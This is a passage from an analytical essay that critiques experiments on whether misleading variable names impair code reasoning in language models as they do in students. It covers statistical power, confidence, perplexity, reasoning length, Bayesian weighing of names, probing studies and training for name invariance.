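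The existing data contain too few answers to analyze the drops well. Each function's human drop is the difference between two averages of about six answers each, so its standard error is about 28 points. If the true drops varied between functions with a standard deviation of 15 points, even a perfect predictor of them would have an expected correlation of only about 0.47 with the measured drops. With 20 functions, a correlation must reach 0.44 to be significant, so a model misled by names exactly as people are would fail the test almost half the time. Raising the expected correlation to 0.9 would take nearly 90 answers to each version of each function. For two versions of 20 functions, that is about 3,500 answers, or nearly 300 students answering 12 questions each.

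### The experts who improved

Students classed as experts got 40.5% of answers right with original names and 55.6% with misleading ones. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen conclude that experts rely less on names and more on the code's structure, and that no model reproduces this pattern.

An "expert" here is an undergraduate who reported more than a year's experience with the language. The percentages correspond to 17 correct answers out of 42 with original names and 15 out of 27 with misleading ones. If the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

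*SE = √[0.405 × 0.595 / 42 + 0.556 × 0.444 / 27] ≈ 0.122*

The improvement is 15 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 39. Four more wrong answers among the 27 would have erased it. It is also the largest of 12 possible changes (three experience levels, each with four altered versions), and the largest of 12 noisy estimates is usually too high.

A claim about expertise also requires comparing the experts with other students. Students with no experience of the language fell from 13 correct answers out of 38 to 10 out of 38, or 8 percentage points. The experts' change was 23 points better, but the interval for this difference runs from 9 points worse to 54 points better. Experience may well protect people from misleading names, since experienced readers have more ways to check them, but this experiment can't establish that it does.

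DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy did improve, from 9.4% with original names to 13.4% with misleading ones. Few people would conclude from this that it reasons like an expert, because it improved by the same amount with neutral names and was still wrong most of the time. We should interpret the students' results with the same caution.

The researchers also asked whether models resemble beginners or experts more closely. Reasoning models correlated with students at all three levels of experience, with average correlations between about 0.24 and 0.30, and no level stood out. But the experts gave only about 150 answers across the 100 combinations, or one or two per combination, so the data are too noisy to make a real difference between the levels easy to detect.

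### Confident errors

A misleading name might lead the reader to a wrong answer and also make them confident in it. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested this on a separate set of 50 functions, which they gave to nine models but not to students. They measured confidence by the average probability that a model assigned to the tokens it wrote, adjusted for differences between models. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the model's confidence was at least one standard deviation above average.

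Misleading names did not generally make models more confident in their wrong answers. When misleading names replaced neutral ones, confidence in wrong answers fell on 26 functions and rose on 24. It tended to fall in models trained for code and rise in the two distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers did find more confident errors in a small group of answers where the new names were especially far in meaning from the old ones and an unusually large share of the model's uncertainty fell on the names as it wrote its response. Confident errors made up 10% of answers in this group (8 of 80), compared with 5% (10 of 202) when both features were low. The interval for the difference runs from −2 to 12 points, so it could be due to chance. Accuracy was also lower in the group, at 21% against 32%, but that gap is just within the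 range of chance too. An experimenter could test the idea properly by choosing names in advance to be either close or distant in meaning and collecting the same number of answers for each.

This comparison lacks human confidence data because Nguyen and colleagues recorded the students' answers and times but did not ask how sure they were. Quick wrong answers may come from students who trusted a name or from students who gave up. A one-line confidence rating after each question would distinguish these two groups, and models could give the same rating in words.

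### Code that surprises models and people

Models and people can also be compared while they read code, before either gives an answer. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) used existing recordings of electrical brain activity from 24 programmers reading short pieces of Java. The code came in 72 pairs, each with a confusing version and a clearer one that did the same thing. For example, `R = 3 + V1++` sets `R` to 3 plus the original value of `V1` and also increases `V1` by 1. The clearer version increases `V1` in a separate statement.

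The researchers measured the model's *perplexity*, which for a single token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1/500 has a perplexity of 500. In the programmers, the researchers measured a brain response that peaks around 600 milliseconds after the eyes land on something. In ordinary reading, this response tends to follow a word that makes sense but isn't the one the reader expected.

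The confusing parts of the code had higher perplexity than their clearer counterparts. Among the confusing versions, parts with higher perplexity also tended to produce stronger brain responses, with a correlation of 0.47. Among the clearer versions, the correlation was 0.05. The researchers calculated the two correlations separately, so the 0.47 can't simply reflect confusing code being harder for everyone. Their main analysis used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and they found very similar results with several other models.

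This is good evidence that some code is unexpected to both models and people, but it isn't evidence about names, because both versions of each example use neutral variable names such as `V1` and `R` and differ only in structure. Perplexity also measures how unexpected the code is to a model, not whether the model understands it. A model could assign `V1++` a low probability and still work out its effect correctly, just as a programmer could be surprised by it and still work it out.

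Testing names would need a slightly different method. When Abdelsalam and colleagues used peaks in perplexity to find confusing code automatically, they left out peaks on identifiers, because names that appear early in a program are hard to predict whether or not they are confusing. An experimenter could instead measure perplexity on the logic that follows the name. If `largest_odd` misleads a model, the line that adds each number to the total should have higher perplexity than it does when the function is named `func1`. The experimenter could then compare this with how long people look at the same line.

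### Reasoning length and human time

Bad names can make people and models work harder without making their answers less accurate, so a comparison should also include how long people take and how many tokens reasoning models write before answering.

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) found a close match between how long people took and how much reasoning models wrote on seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic and visual puzzles (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the average correlation was 0.57 between problems of the same kind and 0.97 between the seven kinds. The second figure is based on only seven points and mostly shows that arithmetic is quick and visual puzzles are slow for both people and models.

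None of the seven kinds was a test of reading code, and the match between tokens and human time does not hold everywhere. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general relationship between the two on tasks with invented words. The match also seems to depend on how a model learned to reason. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 but only 0.34 for smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning. One of those smaller models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was the strongest model in the comparison with students.

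Le, Nguyen and Nguyen report that models wrote more as obfuscation increased. When models answered correctly, they wrote an average of 911 tokens with original names, 925 with neutral names, 962 with misleading names and 976 with flattened code. The students' times jumped with any obfuscation but stayed level as it increased. The researchers conclude that models increase their effort gradually, whereas people switch to a slower way of reading once code is obfuscated.

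But the token counts come from the 50 functions that no student saw, so different programs could account for the different patterns. The models' increase is also small. Replacing the original names with misleading ones added 51 tokens, and longer names could explain all of them. If `n` takes one token and `_lastNSecs` takes four, a model that mentions the variable 40 times in its working uses 120 more tokens for the longer name without any additional reasoning. An experimenter can correct for this by replacing every name in the working with a one-token placeholder before counting.

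People take longer on longer items partly because they have more to read. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between item length and the time people took, so it removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. Renaming experiments need the same adjustment, particularly if the misleading names are longer than the originals.

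People and models can put more effort into the same problems but still use that effort differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the visual puzzles, people spent about 27% longer on attempts that succeeded, probably because some of those who failed had given up early. Models wrote more when they failed. Even so, models generally wrote more on the puzzles that took people longer.

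The students tended to take longer to answer correctly than incorrectly when the code had misleading names. If the slower students were checking the names against the logic, a model that does the same should write more when it answers correctly. In Le, Nguyen and Nguyen's data, the models' wrong answers were slightly longer than their correct ones in every version, but the difference was not significant after controlling for the function and the model. A more informative test would run each model several times on each of the functions the students were given.

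### Making the comparison fair

A model and a person can perform differently because they were tested under different conditions. The table shows how conditions differed between the students and the seven models, and what would make those conditions more similar.

| | Students | Models | A fairer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | One form of question | 21 prompts, averaged | The same wording for both |
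| Practice | None described | A worked example in some prompts | The same worked examples for both |
| Working | Pencil and paper | Written steps, unless the prompt discouraged them | Written working for both, or for neither |
| Time | 75 minutes for 12 questions | A token limit in some prompts | Limits loose enough for nearly everyone to finish |
| Incentives | Recruited from a course | None needed | Payment to people for correct answers |
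| Scoring | People judged near-matches | Exact matches only | One set of rules, applied without knowing who answered |

Scoring is the easiest of these to get right, but errors in it can distort the comparison the most without being noticed. Suppose a function returns the list `["Hi"]` and the reader answers "Hi". A lenient marker may accept this from a student while a scoring program rejects it from a model. If neutral names make readers more careful about the format, as they may have done for the students, the difference in marking would change the apparent drop from renaming as well as the overall score.

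Instructions matter most when they mention names. A warning that some names may be misleading prompts readers to check them, so either both people and models should receive it or neither should. The same applies to a worked example, because accurate names in it may lead readers to trust the names that follow.

Incentives affect people more than models. Many of the students seem to have guessed, and a misleading name can't lower a guesser's accuracy much. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, people and models both had to choose exactly two cards in a logic puzzle. Human performance was low overall, but people who answered more slowly beat chance when the puzzle used realistic rules. The human baseline therefore depends on how hard people try. An experimenter can pay for accuracy and include a few easy questions to identify people who aren't trying, provided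 they fix the rule for excluding those people in advance.

The participants should also know the programming language. Many of the students had never used one or both of the languages, while all seven models had presumably seen large amounts of both. Someone who doesn't know what `%` does will get `total_even` wrong whatever name it is given. A short test before the experiment would measure knowledge of the language better than years of experience.

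The programs also need to suit both models and people. Inputs long enough to challenge the newest models could make the functions impossible for people. One solution is to give both groups a range of input lengths, find the length at which each group gets, say, 80% right with the original names, and compare how much accuracy drops at those lengths when the names are changed. The questions then differ between the groups, but the programs are the same, and neither group is guessing or close to perfect.

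Finally, 500 answers from repeated runs of one model show how consistent that model is, but they don't show how much readers differ from one another, as the students' answers do. To say that a model is unusually easy to mislead, an experimenter needs to know how much the accuracy drops caused by misleading names vary among people. If the average person loses 2 points but one in five loses 15, a model that loses 12 is within the normal human range. Estimating that spread requires many more than 12 questions per person, because two or three programs with misleading names are too few to measure one person's drop meaningfully.

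## Judging whether a drop is a failure to reason

Even if a careful experiment showed that misleading names lowered a model's accuracy by 12 points and people's by 2, it would not settle whether the model failed to reason. Researchers disagree about this, largely because they disagree about how a good reader should treat names.

### The strict view

On the strictest view, any drop when only the names change shows surface matching, because a reader who works from a program's logic would give the same answer. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, interpret the published drops this way and conclude that language models rely heavily on naming patterns instead of meaning. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply a similar standard to analogy problems. They expect a robust reasoner to do about as well on an altered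 problem as on the original, and one that depends on shortcuts to do much worse.

A systematic drop does show that the names affected the answers, but it doesn't show that the model relies only on surface matching. A model that never uses the logic would show a drop, and so would one that traces 95% of programs correctly and relies on the name for the rest.

Işık and Li also overstate the evidence. They cite losses of up to 70% in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experiments, but the largest came from rewriting loops, and most models' scores went up when only the names changed.

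### What a rational reader would do

Names are usually informative, so Shen and colleagues hold that a good reader should use them. They fault a reader only for giving names too much weight relative to the code. Probability theory can make "too much" more precise.

Suppose a reader sees the version of `total_even` that carries the name `largest_odd`, with the input [4, 3, 7, 12, 5, 6]. Either the function adds the even numbers and returns 22, or it finds the largest odd number and returns 7. From experience, the reader takes the name to favour the second reading by 20 to 1. The reader also traces the code and gets 22, but knows that such traces sometimes go wrong, so this result favours the first reading by only 9 to 1. With no other reason to prefer either reading, Bayes' rule gives

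*P(wrong reading) = 20 / (20 + 9) ≈ 0.69*

This reader has traced the code correctly and weighed the evidence properly, but should still choose the wrong answer. If the trace were reliable enough to favour the right reading by 99 to 1, the probability of that reading would be 99 / (99 + 20), or about 0.83.

The table extends the example to accurate and neutral names. It gives the probability that the reader should assign to the right reading, assuming that an accurate name favours that reading by 20 to 1 and a neutral name favours neither reading.

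| Strength of the trace | Accurate name | Neutral name | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 99 to 1 | Over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

A rational reader therefore loses confidence as names get worse, unless their trace of the code is infallible. Trusting names can also be a good policy. If 20 out of 21 names are accurate, a reader who always trusts them is right about 95% of the time, while one who ignores names and relies on a trace might be right 90% of the time. On a test made up entirely of misleading names, the first reader is always wrong and the second is still right 90% of the time.

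Trusting a name is harder to excuse when checking takes little effort. Someone skimming a large project can reasonably do it, but someone who has to state the exact output for a list of six numbers has good reason to trace the loop again. Two independent traces that both give 22 favour the right reading by 81 to 1, which raises its probability to 0.80, though a second trace that repeats the first one's mistakes adds no evidence.

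A single drop in accuracy also can't distinguish weak tracing from strong trust in names. Suppose a reader's trace favours the right reading by 99 to 1, but the reader takes the name to favour the wrong one by 220 to 1. Like the earlier reader, this one gives the wrong reading a probability of 0.69. Neutral names separate the two cases, because without the false name this reader would be 99% sure of the right answer and the earlier one only 90% sure. Whether 220 to 1 is too much trust still depends on how often names in real code are false, which a drop in accuracy doesn't measure.

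A more informative test is how the drop changes with better tracing or a warning. If a warning reduces the weight of the name from 20-to-1 to 2-to-1, the reader with the 9-to-1 trace should raise the probability of the right reading from 0.31 to 0.82. A reader whose answers don't change after a credible warning is not weighing the evidence well. Shen and colleagues found mixed results. False names had little effect on inferring a variable's type when nearby code settled it, but warnings did not eliminate the harm false names did to summaries.

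### People make similar mistakes

The argument "All mammals can fly; all dogs are mammals; therefore all dogs can fly" is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises. But people are more likely to reject a valid argument when its conclusion is unbelievable, which is known as a *content effect*. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen and colleagues tested people and language models on arguments like this, on whether one sentence follows from another, and on a logic puzzle with cards. Both people and models answered more accurately when the content supported the logic. Similarly, the name `largest_odd` leads a reader to expect something different from what the loop does.

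If people make such mistakes too, it is unfair to judge a model against a reader who never does. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner calls the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence *anthropofabulation*. Assuming that a competent programmer would ignore a bad name is an example of this bias, since the original names in `replaceChars` misled professionals in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment.

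But a mistake that people also make is still a mistake, and psychologists count rejecting a valid argument as a reasoning error whoever does it. Similar scores can also have different causes, and even the correlations between the functions that were hard for students and those that were hard for models may only reflect how difficult the functions were. The human evidence does show that being misled by a name doesn't prove an inability to reason, because those professionals were misled and could certainly reason about code.

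### Ability and performance

A reader may also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability under test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows (*competence*) and what it does when tested (*performance*). Infants stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect unsupported objects to fall. They drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but that may be because they can't control their hands well.

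The distinction can also confirm that a difference in ability is real. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the ability. Someone who blames a model's drop on the test conditions should likewise say which condition was responsible and show that the drop shrinks when it is removed.

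Firestone recommends giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each. In one example, image classifiers label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle. People would never describe it that way, but when they had to choose from a few of the machine's labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Renaming tests can also restrict how a model responds, for example by making it answer immediately.

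Another of Firestone's examples is closer to the conflict between names and logic. People shown a cat with an elephant's skin texture see a cat, but many image classifiers answered "elephant". Researchers then trained classifiers on pictures in which texture no longer revealed the object, and these classifiers relied on shape. Firestone concludes that such systems could always have used shape but didn't need to. That is true of the type of system, but retraining changes the individual model. If a model stops following false names after a change of prompt, it could already ignore them, but if it needs new training, the experiment shows only that such a model can learn to.

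### The dispute over altered analogies

A dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard it is to separate ability from performance. If `a b c d` becomes `a b c e`, what does `i j k l` become? Most people say `i j k m`. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better on such problems than 57 undergraduates. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), and later Lewis and Mitchell, objected that the model might be relying on similar problems in its training data. Both pairs tested it with altered alphabets.

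In one of these alphabets, *b* and *u* swap places, so *b* comes after *t*. By the same rule, `q r s t` should become `q r s b`. In Lewis and Mitchell's experiments on simple problems, people remained accurate with altered alphabets, but GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse. When asked which letter came before or after a given one, the models were usually right, so they seem to have understood the new alphabets. On harder problems the contrast was smaller, because people and models both did badly even with the ordinary alphabet.

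Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that an unfamiliar alphabet requires counting positions in a list, which language models do poorly, so the drop might be weak evidence about their ability to reason by analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code to find the letters' positions, its accuracy did not differ significantly from people's. Of its remaining errors, 46% followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

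The reply is good evidence that GPT-4 could often find the rule, but it doesn't establish that counting was the problem. When GPT-4 had no code, Webb and colleagues told it to give only the answer, whereas with code it usually wrote out its reasoning first. The improvement could have come from the written steps, the code or both. Lewis and Mitchell's questions about neighbouring letters are also some evidence against the counting explanation, although finding one neighbour is easier than solving a whole problem.

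Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments used grids of digits with one entry missing. Replacing the digits with other symbols, the change most like renaming, made little difference to people's or models' performance. Moving the blank lowered only the models' performance. A model can therefore handle unfamiliar symbols and still depend on a familiar layout, so a drop after one harmless change doesn't show how the model will respond to another. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell about as much when researchers reworded the prompt as when they renamed the identifiers, so a drop after renaming may not be due to the names themselves.

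### What different results support

How a drop responds to further changes is more informative than its size. The table lists the main patterns an experimenter might find when testing output prediction.

| Result | What it supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls with neutral names, but no further with misleading ones | The model used the original names as clues or cues for recall, and false meanings did little extra harm | Whether natural alternative names also lower accuracy, which would suggest recall |
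| Many wrong answers match the donor program's | The false names steered the model | Whether these answers disappear when the names come from a third program |
| The drop vanishes when the model reasons for longer | The model can trace the code, but did not do so carefully enough by default | Whether the drop returns when the program runs for longer |
| The drop vanishes after a warning about names | The model can give names less weight | Whether the warning also makes it worse with accurate names |
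| The drop vanishes on new inputs | The original names helped the model recall published answers | Whether the new inputs are equally hard |
| Answers are slower but correct | Bad names made the task harder, but the model still followed the logic | Whether longer names account for the extra tokens |
| The drop remains despite longer reasoning, a warning and new inputs | The model fails to follow the logic when names conflict with it | Whether capable people fail on the same programs |

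Answers that match the donor's are the best evidence that the names influenced the model, but they don't prove that the influence was unreasonable, because the rational reader with the 9-to-1 trace would also answer 7. The case for a reasoning failure is much stronger if the model keeps giving the donor's answers when it has room to trace the code and knows that the names may be false.

A drop that disappears when the model reasons for longer can still matter in practice. If a company checks code using a model with reasoning switched off, the drop affects its customers. It is then a failure of the product, though not evidence that the model lacks the ability to reason about code.

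### Evidence from inside the model

A model might work out what a variable does and then give an answer that follows the name. Researchers can't detect this from its answers alone, but they can examine the numbers it computes as it processes the code. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, looked in these numbers for *variable roles*, a classification Jorma Sajaniemi developed in the psychology of programming. A *gatherer* accumulates values, as `total` does in `total_even`. A *most-wanted holder* keeps the best value so far, as `largest` does in the donor program. In the misleading version of `total_even`, a gatherer has the name of a most-wanted holder.

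The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a variable's role from a model's internal numbers, on five models with between 2 and 12 billion parameters. The probes scored a variable that had a role above one that did not about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the variables neutral names lowered this figure by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points. On the same variables, a classifier given only the name fell from 60% to 49%, so the probes must have used more than the name.

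The probes may still have detected the surrounding code instead of the role itself. Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable lost its role, and the probes scored the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs. A classifier that used only the text of the preceding code reached 75%. In yes-or-no classification, the probes still assigned the lost role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. The renaming test also changed only one variable at a time, so other names and comments could have revealed the role.

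A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can find in it. To test whether the models used information about roles, Vasson and colleagues pushed some of the models' internal numbers towards or away from a role while the models wrote code. This often changed the roles in the program, but the resulting program was usually incorrect. Role changes that left a working program were not clearly more common than after random pushes.

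The same probes could help explain why a model follows a misleading name. If a probe identifies `largest` as a gatherer but the model answers 7, the right information is available, but the model follows the name instead. If the probe identifies `largest` as a most-wanted holder, the name has probably affected how the model represents the code. Vasson and colleagues tested only neutral names, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

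The gap can also be visible in what a model writes. In Guzmán Lorenzo's small case study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote obfuscated code and usually kept false names while correctly describing the operations in comments. The false names make the rewritten code worse for readers, but they are poor evidence that the model misunderstood it. Being asked to recover the original code also gave the model a reason to keep its names, and the false names were much rarer when it was asked to write a fresh implementation.

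### Training models to depend less on names

If dependence on names comes from training, different training might reduce it. Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues (2021), in *DOBF*, replaced identifiers with placeholders and trained a model to recover the original names, which it had to infer largely from the rest of the code. For a function that adds the even numbers in a list, the model generated the name `even_sum`. The model outperformed existing methods by up to 12.2% in translating between programming languages and 5.3% in code search.

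A single false name could still mislead the model. Two standard ways to explore a network are breadth-first search (BFS), which keeps its waiting items in a queue, and depth-first search, which keeps them in a stack. The model recognised a depth-first search when the list of waiting items had a placeholder name, but labelled the same search `bfs` when the list was named `queue`.

In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models from the start on pairs of original and obfuscated programs, teaching them to translate in both directions. They compared these with models of the same size given ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The table shows how often their largest models, with 2.8 billion parameters, completed a program correctly in ReCode after one variable was renamed.

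| New name | Ordinary training | Training with obfuscated code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested by CodeBERT | 36.0% | 45.0% | 9.0 |
| Random string | 25.8% | 38.1% | 12.4 |
| Placeholder | 15.0% | 23.3% | 8.3 |

After the new training, scores rose with every kind of name, but the gap between CodeBERT's suggestions and placeholders stayed at about 21 to 22 points. This is surprising because the models had seen huge numbers of placeholders in training. The gap between suggestions and random strings narrowed from about 10 points to 7. The training also improved performance on tasks unrelated to renaming, so much of the gain seems to come from a better model overall. A higher score on renamed code therefore doesn't by itself show that a model depends less on names.

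Paul and colleagues found little benefit from giving obfuscated code to models that had already finished ordinary training, and concluded that models need to see it early. But this later training used only 8 billion tokens of obfuscated code, compared with 88 billion in the main experiment, so the amount may have mattered as much as the timing.

Işık and Li went further and designed a model that renaming cannot affect. It makes a separate copy of the input for each variable. In the copy for `x`, one symbol marks every `x` and another marks all the other variables. The model processes every copy the same way and combines the results regardless of their order. Renaming the variables only reorders the copies, so the model must give the same answer with the names changed to match.

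One of their tests was to find values that make a logical formula true. They also measured how consistent each model's answers were under renaming:

*consistency = 1 − (u − 1) / (r − 1)*

Here *r* is the number of renamed versions of a formula, and *u* is the number of different answers that remain after translating the variables back to their original names.

| Model | Correct | Consistency with 3, 4 and 5 variables |
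|---|---|---|
| Symbol-invariant model, 800,000 training examples | 98.0% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Symbol-invariant model, 80,000 training examples | 70.4% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.7% | 43%, 30%, 1% |

The model with less training was perfectly consistent but wrong about 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 was almost always right but very inconsistent, which is possible because a formula can have several correct answers. For example, setting either variable to true satisfies "*a* or *b*". A model that always chooses *a* is still right after the two names are swapped, but its answer now refers to the other variable, so its consistency is zero. The names influenced which correct answer GPT-5.2 chose, which is not a failure of logic. In output prediction, however, only one answer is correct, so a model that gives different answers after renaming must be wrong at least once.

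Only a change of architecture can guarantee consistency. Işık and Li maintain that nothing less can solve the problem, but in their own comparison an ordinary transformer with renaming built into its training reached 93% to nearly 100% consistency on the same task. The architecture that guarantees consistency also needs more computation with each extra variable. They tested it on logical formulas with up to ten variables, while a real program may have hundreds.

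Robustness to names, whether it comes from training or from design, is therefore not enough to show reasoning. The model may still be recognising a familiar structure. Changing the logic, as SCRBench does, would reveal this. For example, if the test in `total_even` becomes `% 2 == 1`, the function adds the odd numbers, and the answer for [4, 3, 7, 12, 5, 6] changes from 22 to 15. A model that only recognises the usual loop would still answer 22.
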